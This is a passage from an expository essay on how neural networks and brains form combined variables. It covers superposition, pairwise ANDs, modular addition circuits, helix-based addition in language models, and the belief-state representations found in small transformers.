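Networks also share neurons under squared error in the pairwise-AND task. *Compressed Computation*, a separate study by Adam Newgas with a similar title, trained networks to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 yes/no inputs, with three inputs active at a time. In networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, every neuron contributed to every output. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in no visible pattern.

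One can read an AND from this using the same sign rule as in the random layers of Hänni and colleagues. For inputs 1 and 2, the neurons fall into four groups according to their weights on the two inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs active, the groups respond as follows.

| Inputs present | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 for input 1, −0.25 for input 2 | −0.25 for input 1, 0.1 for input 2 | Both weights −0.25 |
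|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups and subtracting the middle two gives 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, and multiplying by four gives the AND. Averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces the noise from other active inputs.

Even networks with enough neurons to give each AND its own spread the computation over all of them. Newgas attributes this to lower noise and to weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours many small ones. As in Chan's small networks, then, sharing does not require a shortage of neurons. Training may also contribute less than it seems to, because a network with its first layer frozen at random values learned similar read-offs.

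The method depends on sparsity. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, some networks, mainly those with no more neurons than inputs, failed to compute the AND and instead output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. This sum blends the inputs, but only as the best available substitute for the AND.

Continuous inputs and yes/no outputs lead to a similar code. Gibson (2026), in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, gave a small network a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) with varying strengths. The network had to assign equal probability to every token on the list and none to the others. It learned something close to a Bloom filter, a standard way of storing a set in a row of switches. Adding an item turns on the few switches assigned to it, and an item counts as present if all its switches are on. The filter therefore never misses an item but sometimes counts an absent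 one as present.

In Gibson's network the switches are neurons, and each token has an apparently random set of them. The hidden layer evens out the different strengths, and the output layer checks each token against exactly the set the input layer gave it. The mistakes fit this account. If the listed tokens happen to switch on every neuron of an unlisted token, it gets about the same probability as they do, and their shares stay roughly equal. Such a mistake is still an answer, though a wrong one, to the question "is this token on the list?" Gibson has only partly explained the trained weights and says there is no evidence that language models work this way.

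An earlier design, from Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025), eliminates interference but can run only one small circuit at a time. It divides each layer into blocks and uses a label for the active circuit to silence every block except the one in use. Gibson set the weights by hand, so the design doesn't show what training would produce.

All these trained networks keep the task's variables separate, but the experimenters chose the features in advance, as in the proofs, and scored each output against its own target. A network that must produce 100 separate ReLUs will have 100 separate outputs if it does well. The hidden layer is more informative, because training could have arranged it in any way that worked, and each input still ended up with a recognisable code. However, a network with one hidden layer has little opportunity to form intermediate variables that the task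 doesn't specify. Language models have many layers and are not given a list of features, so these results may not carry over to them.

### A task that needs only one answer

Even a tiny network may not keep variables separate if its task doesn't require it. In the blog post *computation in superposition two handcrafted models*, the task is to recognise eight famous athletes from a first and last name. The network outputs "famous" for Babe Ruth and "not famous" for Peyton Ruth.

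The authors expected the network to share neurons between athletes. In the solution they designed, each of six neurons fires for four of the athletes, and each athlete activates three neurons. Each active neuron counts as a vote, and a name needs three votes to be classed as famous. Peyton Ruth gets only two, from the neurons that cover both Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth. The trained six-neuron network used some voting of this kind, but also a method the authors hadn't thought of.

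That method gives each first name a number and the matching last name its negative. For example, Babe is 1 and Ruth is −1, while Peyton is 2 and Manning is −2. Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning both add up to 0, but Peyton Ruth adds up to 1. Two neurons, one for positive totals and one for negative ones, detect any mismatch. They can handle any number of athletes as long as no two athletes share a name.

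The total is a combined variable in the full sense, because it depends usefully on every name and nobody would have a word for it. It doesn't reveal which athlete the network has recognised, since all the famous pairs give zero. But a shortage of neurons did not force the network to use the total, because the authors' voting scheme also fits in six neurons. The network could use it because the task needed only one yes/no answer. The authors suggest that a larger network that had to recall facts about each athlete would need to preserve each athlete's identity, which seems right.

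### Features that occur together

*Toy Models of Superposition* gives the clearest case of merging under scarcity. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store six features in two dimensions and then reproduce them. The features came in three pairs, whose members were always active together but had independently varying values. When the pairs were rarely active, the directions representing the six features formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the pairs became more common, the two directions in each pair moved together until they coincided. The network then had three combined variables, one for the sum of each pair, and had lost the differences between the members.

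In the hexagon, the features overlap, but each has its own direction and can be read off separately, though with some noise. After the merger, a pair with values 0.9 and 0.1 is represented the same way as a pair with values 0.5 and 0.5, so no read-off can distinguish them.

Correlation explains why the sum is worth keeping. Suppose two quantities each have variance 1 and there is room for only one number. If they are uncorrelated, keeping either one of them or their sum loses a variance of 1. If their correlation is 0.8, keeping one and estimating the other from it loses 0.36, while keeping the sum loses only 0.2. So for weighted sums, merging features preserves more variance than dropping one only when the features are correlated.

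Elhage and colleagues report that their networks make correlated features perpendicular if there is room, place them close together if there isn't, and merge them only when neither is possible.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar storage network on Wikipedia text, which has much richer correlations than three pairs. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network has to compress this record into a few hundred dimensions and then reconstruct it.

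Prieto and colleagues found that interference can help when features are correlated. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and their directions overlap, so the presence of "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which usually makes that reading more accurate. When "Christmas" is absent, a negative bias and the ReLU can remove the small reading that "December" produces.

For some rarer words, the network's output depends mostly on the other words in the passage. The network barely reconstructs "Beatles" when that is the only word in the input. On real passages, its output accounts for more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" appears, and context improves the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contain the word. The output for "Beatles" depends on the band members' surnames, and the network would do worse without that dependence. This output may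 mean something closer to "this passage is about the Beatles" than to "this word appears".

Words can overlap in this way without merging. The directions for the twelve months lie in a circle, because months near each other in the year tend to appear in the same passages. No two of these directions are perpendicular, yet a separate weighted-sum decoder recovered the individual months with 98 percent of their variation explained. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the pairs in the 2022 experiment merged because that data had no minor directions of variation that could be discarded. In text, a modest number of dimensions captures most of the variation and still leaves many words distinguishable.

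The arrangement also changes with the number of dimensions. Related words such as verbs, proper names and sports terms formed clear clusters with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, but weight decay restored the clusters at 800. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. In the idealised case, reading each feature separately and filtering out the interference requires a total squared weight about equal to the number of features, while relying on correlations requires only about the number of dimensions. Weight decay therefore favours relying on correlations even when there is enough space to read each feature separately.

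The merging in these experiments requires correlated data and too few dimensions to hold it. Computation cannot be the cause, because the networks only have to return their inputs. Their hidden layer is purely linear, and a network with no nonlinear step at all merges correlated features in much the same way. By contrast, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's networks compute twice as many nonlinear functions as they have neurons, on independent inputs, and keep the functions separate.

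A layer that is short of neurons is also short of dimensions, and the features of language are plainly correlated, so real networks may well face both conditions while they compute. None of these experiments trains a network to compute separate functions of correlated features with too few neurons. If two features nearly always occur together, such a network would lose little by computing one function of their sum, and training on squared error might lead it to do so.

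## Combined variables that arise with neurons to spare

When Elhage and colleagues' small networks merged two features, they lost information that a wider layer would have kept. Networks also combine their inputs when they have neurons to spare, because many functions depend on how two inputs relate to each other. Multiplication is a simple case, and Chan used it as an example of polysemantic neurons without superposition.

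### Multiplying two numbers

A single ReLU neuron cannot multiply its inputs, but a layer of them can do so approximately by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

If x is 3 and y is 2, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. The identity helps because squaring takes only one input, and ReLUs can approximate any smooth function of one number with connected straight line segments. For example, t² can be approximated by ReLU(t) + 2ReLU(t − 1) + 2ReLU(t − 2) and so on. This sum is exact at whole numbers (at t = 5 it is 5 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 25) and at most 0.25 too high in between.

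If x and y both lie between 0 and 5, ten such neurons cover x + y and ten more cover x − y, which can be negative. The layer then computes the product xy to within about 0.06. Although it has plenty of neurons, with twenty for two inputs and one output, none of them depends on x alone or on y alone. For example, the neuron ReLU(x + y − 4) outputs 1 when (x, y) is (5, 0), (0, 5) or (3, 2). A researcher who varied one input at a time would find that this neuron responds to both, and could well call it polysemantic.

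One can also treat x + y and x − y as the natural variables for this task, and x and y as a less convenient form of the input. If x and y are the sides of a rectangle, x + y is half its perimeter and x − y measures how far it is from square. By the identity, a rectangle with a given perimeter has less area the further it is from square. On this reading, each neuron tracks one sensible quantity. Chan had some sympathy with this reading and thought the choice was arguably a matter of perspective.

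Both readings give the same account of everything the layer computes. There is no superposition under either reading, because x + y and x − y are perpendicular, like the two features in the earlier two-neuron example.

Multiplication does not require this particular pair of variables. The product also equals ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, which uses x + y but not x − y. For positive numbers, one can also add the logarithms of x and y and then exponentiate the sum. Each method contains at least one unit that depends on both inputs, but they do not all use the same combination.

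### Exclusive-or

A weighted sum of two yes/no inputs a and b cannot give their exclusive-or (one or the other but not both), even with a threshold at the end. For any weighted sum, the scores for "neither" and "both" have the same total as the scores for "a only" and "b only". Exclusive-or would need the first two scores to be below the threshold and the other two above it, so the totals could not be equal.

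One extra neuron solves the problem by computing a AND b, as in the pairwise task. A later layer can then read exclusive-or as the weighted sum a + b − 2(a AND b), which works only because the earlier neuron has already combined the inputs nonlinearly. Two neurons that compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) can replace the AND. Each detects one input without the other, and their sum is exclusive-or.

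Exclusive-or is multiplication when "yes" is −1 and "no" is 1, because the product of two answers is −1 exactly when they differ.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have long recorded neurons with mixed selectivity, meaning that their responses depend on several aspects of a task at once, such as the picture an animal sees and the rule it is following. Miller and Fusi (2013) explain its use with a version of exclusive-or. An animal sees picture A or B, then picture A′ or B′, and has to respond to the related pairs (A with A′, B with B′) but not to the other two. If one neuron encodes the first picture and another encodes the second, no readout neuron that sums and thresholds their activity can pick out the related pairs. A readout neuron can do so if there is also a third neuron that distinguishes A′ from B′ only when the first picture was A.

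There are 16 ways to divide the four picture sequences into "respond" and "don't respond". A threshold on the two specialised neurons can produce 14 of them, all except the exclusive-or and its opposite. A threshold on all three neurons can produce all 16.

Rigotti and colleagues (2013) looked for this advantage in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They counted how many such yes/no divisions a weighted sum with a threshold could read from the recorded population, and used the count to estimate the number of dimensions of the activity. The estimate was high because the neurons combined aspects of the task nonlinearly and in many different ways. It fell sharply when the monkeys made mistakes. The researchers could also decode each aspect of the task from the population after removing each neuron's selectivity for that aspect. So a readout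 with access to enough of these neurons could still recover the separate aspects despite the mixing.

This mixing may also protect against noise. Johnston (2020) showed that populations with nonlinear mixed selectivity produce many fewer decoding errors than those without it, even with the same number of spikes. For example, a specialised code for two yes/no features has one neuron for each value of each feature, so two neurons are active at a time. If each fires once, changing one feature switches one neuron off and another on, which moves the activity a distance of √2, or about 1.4. A mixed code has one neuron for each of the four combinations, so a single neuron can fire twice for the same number of spikes. Any change in the features then moves the activity by √8, or about 2.8, so noise is less likely to cause a mistake.

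Both codes happen to need four neurons here, but with ten yes/no features the specialised code needs 20 and the full mixed code 1,024. The mixed code uses extra neurons to make combinations easy to read, which is the opposite of sharing neurons when they are scarce.

Mixing does more harm when a later stage has to recover the parts. *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (Orhan and Ma, 2015) analysed neurons whose response to several objects is a blend of their responses to each object alone, a pattern often seen in experiments. Some common forms of blending severely reduced how well an ideal decoder could recover the individual objects. The loss was usually greater than that from a large drop in response strength or a large rise in noise, and it grew with the number of objects.

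How accurately a variable can be recovered from mixed neurons depends heavily on how differently the neurons mix the variables. Suppose one neuron outputs (x + y)/2 and another outputs (x − y)/2, each with independent noise of size 1. Adding the outputs gives x with noise of about 1.4. If the second neuron instead outputs 0.6x + 0.4y, recovering x requires taking five times the second output minus four times the first, and the noise rises to about 6.4. Orhan and Ma likewise found that variety in how neurons mix the objects partly reduces the harm from mixing.

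It is still unclear how much nonlinear mixing the brain uses. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited amounts in both areas, though more in the prefrontal cortex. Another study of the prefrontal cortex, *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, found some neurons that responded only to number or only to the decision, and others that responded to both in various combinations.

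The monkeys in that study had to judge whether two numbers were the same, which cannot be determined from either number alone. Early in the task, the neural activity encoded the precise numbers and details such as their order. Later it encoded the decision, "same" or "different", in a few dimensions that did not depend on which numbers had appeared. The readout also worked for pairs of numbers it had not been fitted to. This decision is a combined variable that people have an ordinary word for, and the brain keeps it in a usable form before the animal prepares to act.

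### Three accounts of modular addition

Modular addition is the task where researchers have traced most closely how networks compute a combined variable from their inputs. Numbers in modular addition wrap around like hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Small networks learn the task perfectly, using far more neurons than they have variables. Even so, interpretability researchers needed several attempts to explain how the neurons do it.

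The first account dates from 2023, when Neel Nanda, Chan and colleagues took apart a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. It placed each number on several circles, each of which wraps around at a different rate, and stored the number's sine and cosine on each. To see how this helps, take a dial with 18 marks, 20 degrees apart, and add 1 and 2. The inputs lie at 20 and 40 degrees, so the answer lies at 60 degrees, which is mark 3. Its cosine follows from a standard identity:

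cos 60° = cos 20° × cos 40° − sin 20° × sin 40° = 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.5.

The network then scores each possible answer by how close its mark is to that angle. Several circles work better than one because the right answer scores highest on every circle, while the scores of wrong answers vary from circle to circle.

The identity requires multiplying numbers from one input by numbers from the other, but ReLU neurons don't multiply. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the 2023 analysis described the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turned one into the other.

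In the April 2024 post, Chan guessed that the layer multiplies by using squares, as in the 3 × 2 example. This was reasonable, since the trick works and ReLUs can do it.

Yip and colleagues, including Chan, gave the third account in December 2024. They studied a version of the network that gives both inputs equal, fixed weight, so all the nonlinear computation has to happen in the ReLU layer. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had shown in 2023 that such networks use a different method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm. The network first averages the two positions on the circle. For marks 1 and 2, the average lies in the direction of 30 degrees, halfway between them. The ReLU layer then has to double the angle to reach 60 degrees.

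Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction and pushes the answer towards twice that angle. With eight neurons whose preferred directions are 45 degrees apart, an input at 30 degrees activates four of them.

| Preferred direction | Output | Direction of push |
|---|---|---|
| 315° | 0.26 | 270° |
| 0° | 0.87 | 0° |
| 45° | 0.97 | 90° |
| 90° | 0.50 | 180° |

The pushes towards 0 and 180 degrees partly cancel, leaving 0.37, and those towards 90 and 270 degrees leave 0.71. Together they point to about 63 degrees, close enough to pick mark 3. With sixteen evenly spaced neurons, the angle is 59.7 degrees.

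With infinitely many neurons the sum becomes an integral over all preferred directions φ. If s is the halfway angle and θ is the angle of a candidate answer, then

∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(θ − 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − θ),

which is largest when θ is exactly 2s. The real layer approximates this curve with a finite number of rectangles, one for each neuron.

The weights fit this description well. In the main network, which adds numbers modulo 59, nearly every one of the 512 neurons works mostly on one of four circles, and its output angle is almost exactly twice its input angle. The rectangles come within 3 to 5 percent of the integral. Yip and colleagues also used their account to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error from the weights, without trying every input. That limit is much looser, at 48 to 70 percent, so they had not captured everything that makes the approximation good. In 100 of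 the 151 networks they trained, every neuron had the same main circle for input and output. Within that group, the approximation errors were below 10 percent for 295 of 358 circles, counting each network's circles separately.

The pizza method works poorly when two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is near the centre and has almost no direction. Yip and colleagues found that a weaker second signal in the neurons compensates for this. It wraps around twice as fast and is strongest for such pairs. This explained why the 2023 account had matched the finished scores better (98 percent of their variation) than the pizza method had (86 percent).

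The guess about squares was closer to the truth than this history may suggest. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network of 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the square, the fourth power or the absolute value of the input, but with the input itself or its cube it fell to about 4 percent, which is chance for 23 possible answers.

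These results arise because a ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. In a sum over neurons with evenly spread preferred directions, the first halves cancel, and the second halves behave much like squares. Four squaring neurons at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are enough to double an angle exactly. The pair at 45 and 135 degrees computes the difference of squares from the multiplication example, with the cosine and sine of the halfway angle in place of x and y. The squares are therefore a coarse special case of the sum over directions. Many ReLU neurons with different directions each add a small piece of the answer, so the guess that they combine to form each parabola was wrong.

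Networks that use squares from the start behave similarly. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), each neuron squares a sum of contributions from both inputs, and the network learns the waves that make up its input patterns one at a time, strongest first.

A single neuron's output is a poor guide to the answer because, as He and colleagues show, it combines the correct signal with other terms that depend on the neuron's own direction. They also show that the population removes most of these terms by something like a majority vote. Some errors survive even with ideally spread neurons that square their inputs. For 3 + 5, the scores peak at 8, with two false peaks a little under half as high at 6 and 10 (twice each input). The final step, which turns scores into probabilities, makes the false peaks harmless if the scores are large enough. These errors resemble interference, but the network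 here has 512 neurons for at most 22 sines and cosines.

The neurons also do not need a careful arrangement. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU layer with random angles for each input, and the matching sum of angles at the output, gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds the same matching of angles after training on a more general form of the task. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone on the task does not necessarily settle on a single circle.

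### How language models add

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three older, medium-sized language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, add two numbers from 0 to 99. Although these models had to learn arithmetic from text, along with many other things, all three represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on circles that wrap around every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The paper calls the combined shape a helix.

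The circle of period 10 represents the last digit. For 47 + 38, the inputs are seven tenths and eight tenths of the way around. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of 85. The circle of period 100 gives the rough position of the answer, and the circle of period 2 shows that it is odd.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with a helix fitted to the right one. The helix, which takes only nine numbers to specify, raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they restored the full activity. Using the nine directions in which the activity varied most raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09. The helix did worse than those nine directions on some other tasks, such as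 division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about a number.

The sum then appears as a variable of its own. In GPT-J, attention heads (the parts that move information between words) carry the helices for the two inputs to the end of the problem, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The neurons of layers 14 to 18 build a new helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. The model can solve 80 percent of the problems with about 1 percent of its neurons. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall periodically as either number or the sum changes. A list of the problems that most activate one of these neurons would look strange, although the variable behind it is just a + b.

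Ordinary addition is a weighted sum, so a model could in principle do it without combining anything nonlinearly. But this model stores numbers on circles, and finding the position of a sum on a circle takes products or something equivalent. Whether a combination is necessary can therefore depend on how the inputs are represented. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the circles improve accuracy, much as written digits are more accurate than a slide rule. Their preliminary tests suggest that GPT-J would make many more mistakes if it added using its noisy linear representation of numbers.

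Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. It could use trigonometric products, which are the obvious candidate, or a sum over many directions, as in the modular networks, which would produce the same result. The method may also depend on the type of layer. Llama 3.1 8B has gated layers, which multiply two weighted sums directly and so make such methods less necessary. The helix for the sum had less influence on this model's answers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think the gating may be the reason.

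Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found combinations that are easier to interpret. They replaced the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, with a large set of sparsely active features that approximate them, and traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the answer. Another contains a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. The same feature is active in text with no explicit sum, such as journal citations in which the volume number and the journal's starting year determine the date.

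Such a feature works like an entry in a table that people memorise at school. There are 100 ordered pairs of final digits but only ten possible final digits for the answer, so features for pairs are a fairly wasteful use of space. They may not conflict with the helix, because a feature for numbers ending in 6 picks out one position on the circle of period 10, and the two studies examined different models with different tools.

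### When a joint unit is necessary

There is a simple test for whether a function needs a unit that depends on two inputs jointly. Take two values of each input, x and x′ and y and y′, and calculate

f(x, y) + f(x′, y′) − f(x, y′) − f(x′, y).

If a layer computes f(x, y) as a weighted sum of units that each depend on only one input, then f(x, y) + f(x′, y′) − f(x, y′) − f(x′, y) is always zero, because each unit's contributions cancel. If it is nonzero for any choice of values, at least one unit must depend on both inputs, however many neurons the layer has. For exclusive-or with x = y = 0 and x′ = y′ = 1, it is 0 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. For multiplication with x = 3, x′ = 1, y = 2 and y′ = 1, it is 6 + 1 − 3 − 2 = 2.

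A function can therefore be nonlinear without needing a joint unit. For example, x² + y² is nonlinear and depends on both inputs, but the test gives zero, and a network can compute the two squares in separate neurons and add them. When a function does need a joint unit, that unit can be the output itself. A single neuron with a threshold can compute a AND b from the raw inputs, whereas exclusive-or needs a joint unit before the final threshold.

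The test shows that some combination is necessary, but not which one. A network can multiply with or without computing x − y, and it can compute exclusive-or using either AND or two neurons that detect differences. Later layers would receive the same product or exclusive-or whichever method the network used, so in these small networks x − y and a AND b are only steps. They would become variables in their own right if a later layer also used them for something else, as a network that worked with fields might use the perimeter to estimate the cost of a fence.

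The digit-pair feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku also looks like a step, since it serves to make the answer end in 5, as many other digit pairs would, but it is easy to name. The preferred direction of a single neuron in a modular addition network is a step nobody would have a name for. By contrast, the sum in GPT-J lasts through several layers and later neurons use it, and the decision "same" in the prefrontal cortex outlasts the details of the numbers it came from. Both are lasting combined variables, and their names are familiar partly because the experimenters chose the tasks.

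The positions on the circles in a modular addition network are a less clear-cut case. They are variables, because the later part of the network depends on them. But the 151 networks of Yip and colleagues mostly used three to five circles each, and their choices of circles were spread roughly evenly over all the possible ones. According to He and colleagues, such choices come from the random starting weights, and the wave that begins strongest and best aligned in a neuron tends to dominate it. Two networks can therefore give identical answers while relying on different combined variables. These variables make sense to someone who knows trigonometry but would look like arbitrary stripes to anyone else.

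## Quantities derived for prediction, such as entropy and belief states

The networks in the last section combined their inputs because the task required an answer that depended on both. A network trained only to predict what comes next has no such target, but it may still combine its inputs because some combinations of past observations predict the future better than any single observation.

A derived quantity is a combination of this kind, which the network has to work out, whereas an observed property, such as a thermometer reading, is already in the input. Whether a quantity is derived or observed depends on what the network receives, so entropy would be observed for a network that got it as an input.

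An arbitrary combination of quantities also takes some working out, but it has no use. For example, adding a gas's temperature in kelvin to the number of letters in its name gives 305 for both argon at 300 K and neon at 301 K, but nobody can learn anything about either gas from that total. By contrast, two states with equal entropy have something in common that matters for prediction.

### Entropy in numbers

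Entropy counts microscopic arrangements on a logarithmic scale. If W of them fit what an observer can measure, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

Suppose one mole of gas expands to twice its volume at the same temperature. Each of its N atoms can now be in twice as many places, so W grows by a factor of 2^N and the entropy increases by kN ln 2. For one mole, kN is the gas constant R, about 8.31 J/K, so the increase is about 5.8 J/K.

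Heating instead widens the range of the atoms' velocities. In a monatomic gas such as helium, this range grows as the square root of the temperature in each of the three directions. Doubling the temperature gives each atom 2^(3/2) times as many possible velocities, which adds (3/2)R ln 2 to the entropy per mole.

When a partition between equal volumes of two different gases is opened, each gas spreads into both volumes and gains R ln 2 of entropy per mole. If both sides hold the same gas at the same temperature and pressure, opening the partition does not change the total entropy, because swapping identical atoms does not produce a new arrangement.

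| Change | Entropy added |
|---|---|
| One mole doubles its volume at constant temperature | R ln 2 ≈ 5.8 J/K |
| One mole doubles its temperature at constant volume | (3/2)R ln 2 ≈ 8.6 J/K |
| Two different gases mix, one mole each, from equal volumes | 2R ln 2 ≈ 11.5 J/K |
| Two samples of the same gas mix in the same way | 0 |

The inputs that most strongly activate an entropy direction would therefore look even less related than those in Bushnaq's example. They would include furnaces, leaking cylinders and valves opened between helium and neon, but not valves opened between two tanks of helium.

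A better test compares equal changes in entropy from different causes. Mixing the two gases at 300 K adds 11.5 J/K. Heating both from 300 K to 476 K without mixing them adds the same amount (3R ln(476/300) ≈ 11.5 J/K). If the direction tracks entropy, its reading should rise equally in both cases, and anything the network computes from that reading alone should also change equally. For example, later layers might estimate the energy unavailable for useful work, which is the entropy times the temperature of the surroundings. With surroundings at 300 K, this estimate should rise by about 3,460 joules in either case.

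One can run the test inside the network by copying only the reading from the heated case into the original one. The estimate should then change as if the gases had mixed. A further test could use a cause that played no part in finding the direction. Melting a mole of ice, for example, adds about 22 J/K, so it should have nearly twice the effect of the mixing. A direction that happened to blend "warm" and "mixed" would probably fail.

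A network can compute entropy without neurons that respond to both temperature and mixing. For a fixed amount of ideal gas, mixing adds 11.5 J/K of entropy at any temperature, so the four-term test from the last section gives zero. The network could compute a temperature term in some neurons and a mixing term in others, each easy to name, and then add them. Entropy would still be a single variable if later layers used only the total.

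### Belief states

The best-studied derived quantity in neural networks is the belief state, which is the set of probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden states of a source, given the source's output so far.

Suppose someone repeatedly flips one of two coins. Coin 1 lands heads 80 percent of the time and coin 2 only 20 percent. After each flip, the person has a 10 percent chance of secretly switching to the other coin. An observer who knows all this, but hears only the results, starts by giving each coin a 0.5 probability of being the one in use.

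If the first flip is heads, Bayes's rule multiplies each coin's probability by its chance of producing heads. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for coin 1 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for coin 2, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. After allowing for a swap, the probability that the next flip uses coin 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

| Flips so far | Probability that coin 1 is next | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
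| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Heads, heads | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Heads, tails | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Tails, heads | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The belief depends on every flip and their order, because recent flips reveal more about the coin now in use. Yet an observer who remembers only its current value, such as 0.43, can predict all later flips as well as someone with the full record.

The same update works for any number of hidden states:

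η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probabilities of producing observation x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the new entries, and dividing by this total makes them sum to 1.

### Belief states in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next token from sources of this kind. Their main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces three different tokens. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle to a smaller one inside it, so after many tokens the possible beliefs form a fractal.

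The researchers calculated the correct belief for every input and fitted a weighted sum of the network's 64 final-layer activations to predict it. The predictions reproduced the fractal on a two-dimensional plane. The weighted sum also worked when they fitted it on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point at the centre.

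For Mess3, the belief and the next-token probabilities carry much the same information, so the researchers also tested a source in which the two differ. It produces two random bits, then their exclusive-or, and repeats. Once the position in the cycle is known, the first bit does not help predict the second but is essential for predicting the third. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the 36 possible belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). So the network kept distinctions that did not matter for the next token but would matter later. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

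The Mess3 network formed a combined variable, the belief state, even though it had 64 dimensions and the belief state needs only two.

### Whether the networks use their beliefs

Shai and colleagues noted that they had not tested whether the network used these representations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran that test on the same Mess3 network. They changed the activations so that the fitted belief moved to a new point, and compared the network's output with the correct prediction for that point. When they fitted the belief with an ordinary regression like the original one, the output barely changed.

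Regression can give large weights to directions along which the activations hardly vary, because the weight on each independent direction is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. A direction with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while one with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 5 gets only 0.2. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5 percent of the regression's squared weight, but the network did not use it.

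Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, in effect adds a constant to each variance. A constant of 0.1 would cut the weight of 10 to 0.01 and leave the 0.2 almost unchanged. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best steering. The resulting fit's error was about 40 times higher for reading the belief but about 110 times lower for steering, and the output moved mostly as Bayes's rule predicts. The network therefore seems to use a belief state, but the directions that control its output contain a visibly distorted copy of the ideal one.

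Some of the patterns a transformer forms while computing a belief state are only intermediate steps. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that transformers trained on Mess3 form another fractal partway through the computation, markedly different from the belief fractal, which appears only in the final layer.

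*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) is the closest match to the entropy test. In its data, a binary cause has two effects, each of which agrees with the cause 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the context. Each context uses its own tokens, and the three tokens for the cause and effects come in random order. At 80 percent, if one effect is positive, the cause is positive with probability 0.8 and the other effect is positive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

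In all 45 of Mohammadpour and Franke's trained networks, the tokens for either effect moved the activations along the same direction, and conflicting effects cancelled out. When they moved the activations along that direction directly, the predictions for the cause and for the other effect shifted together, in the proportion that Bayes's rule requires. Different inputs therefore changed one variable, and several predictions depended on it. The direction recorded only which value the evidence favoured, and a later normalisation step made the belief stronger when two effects agreed.

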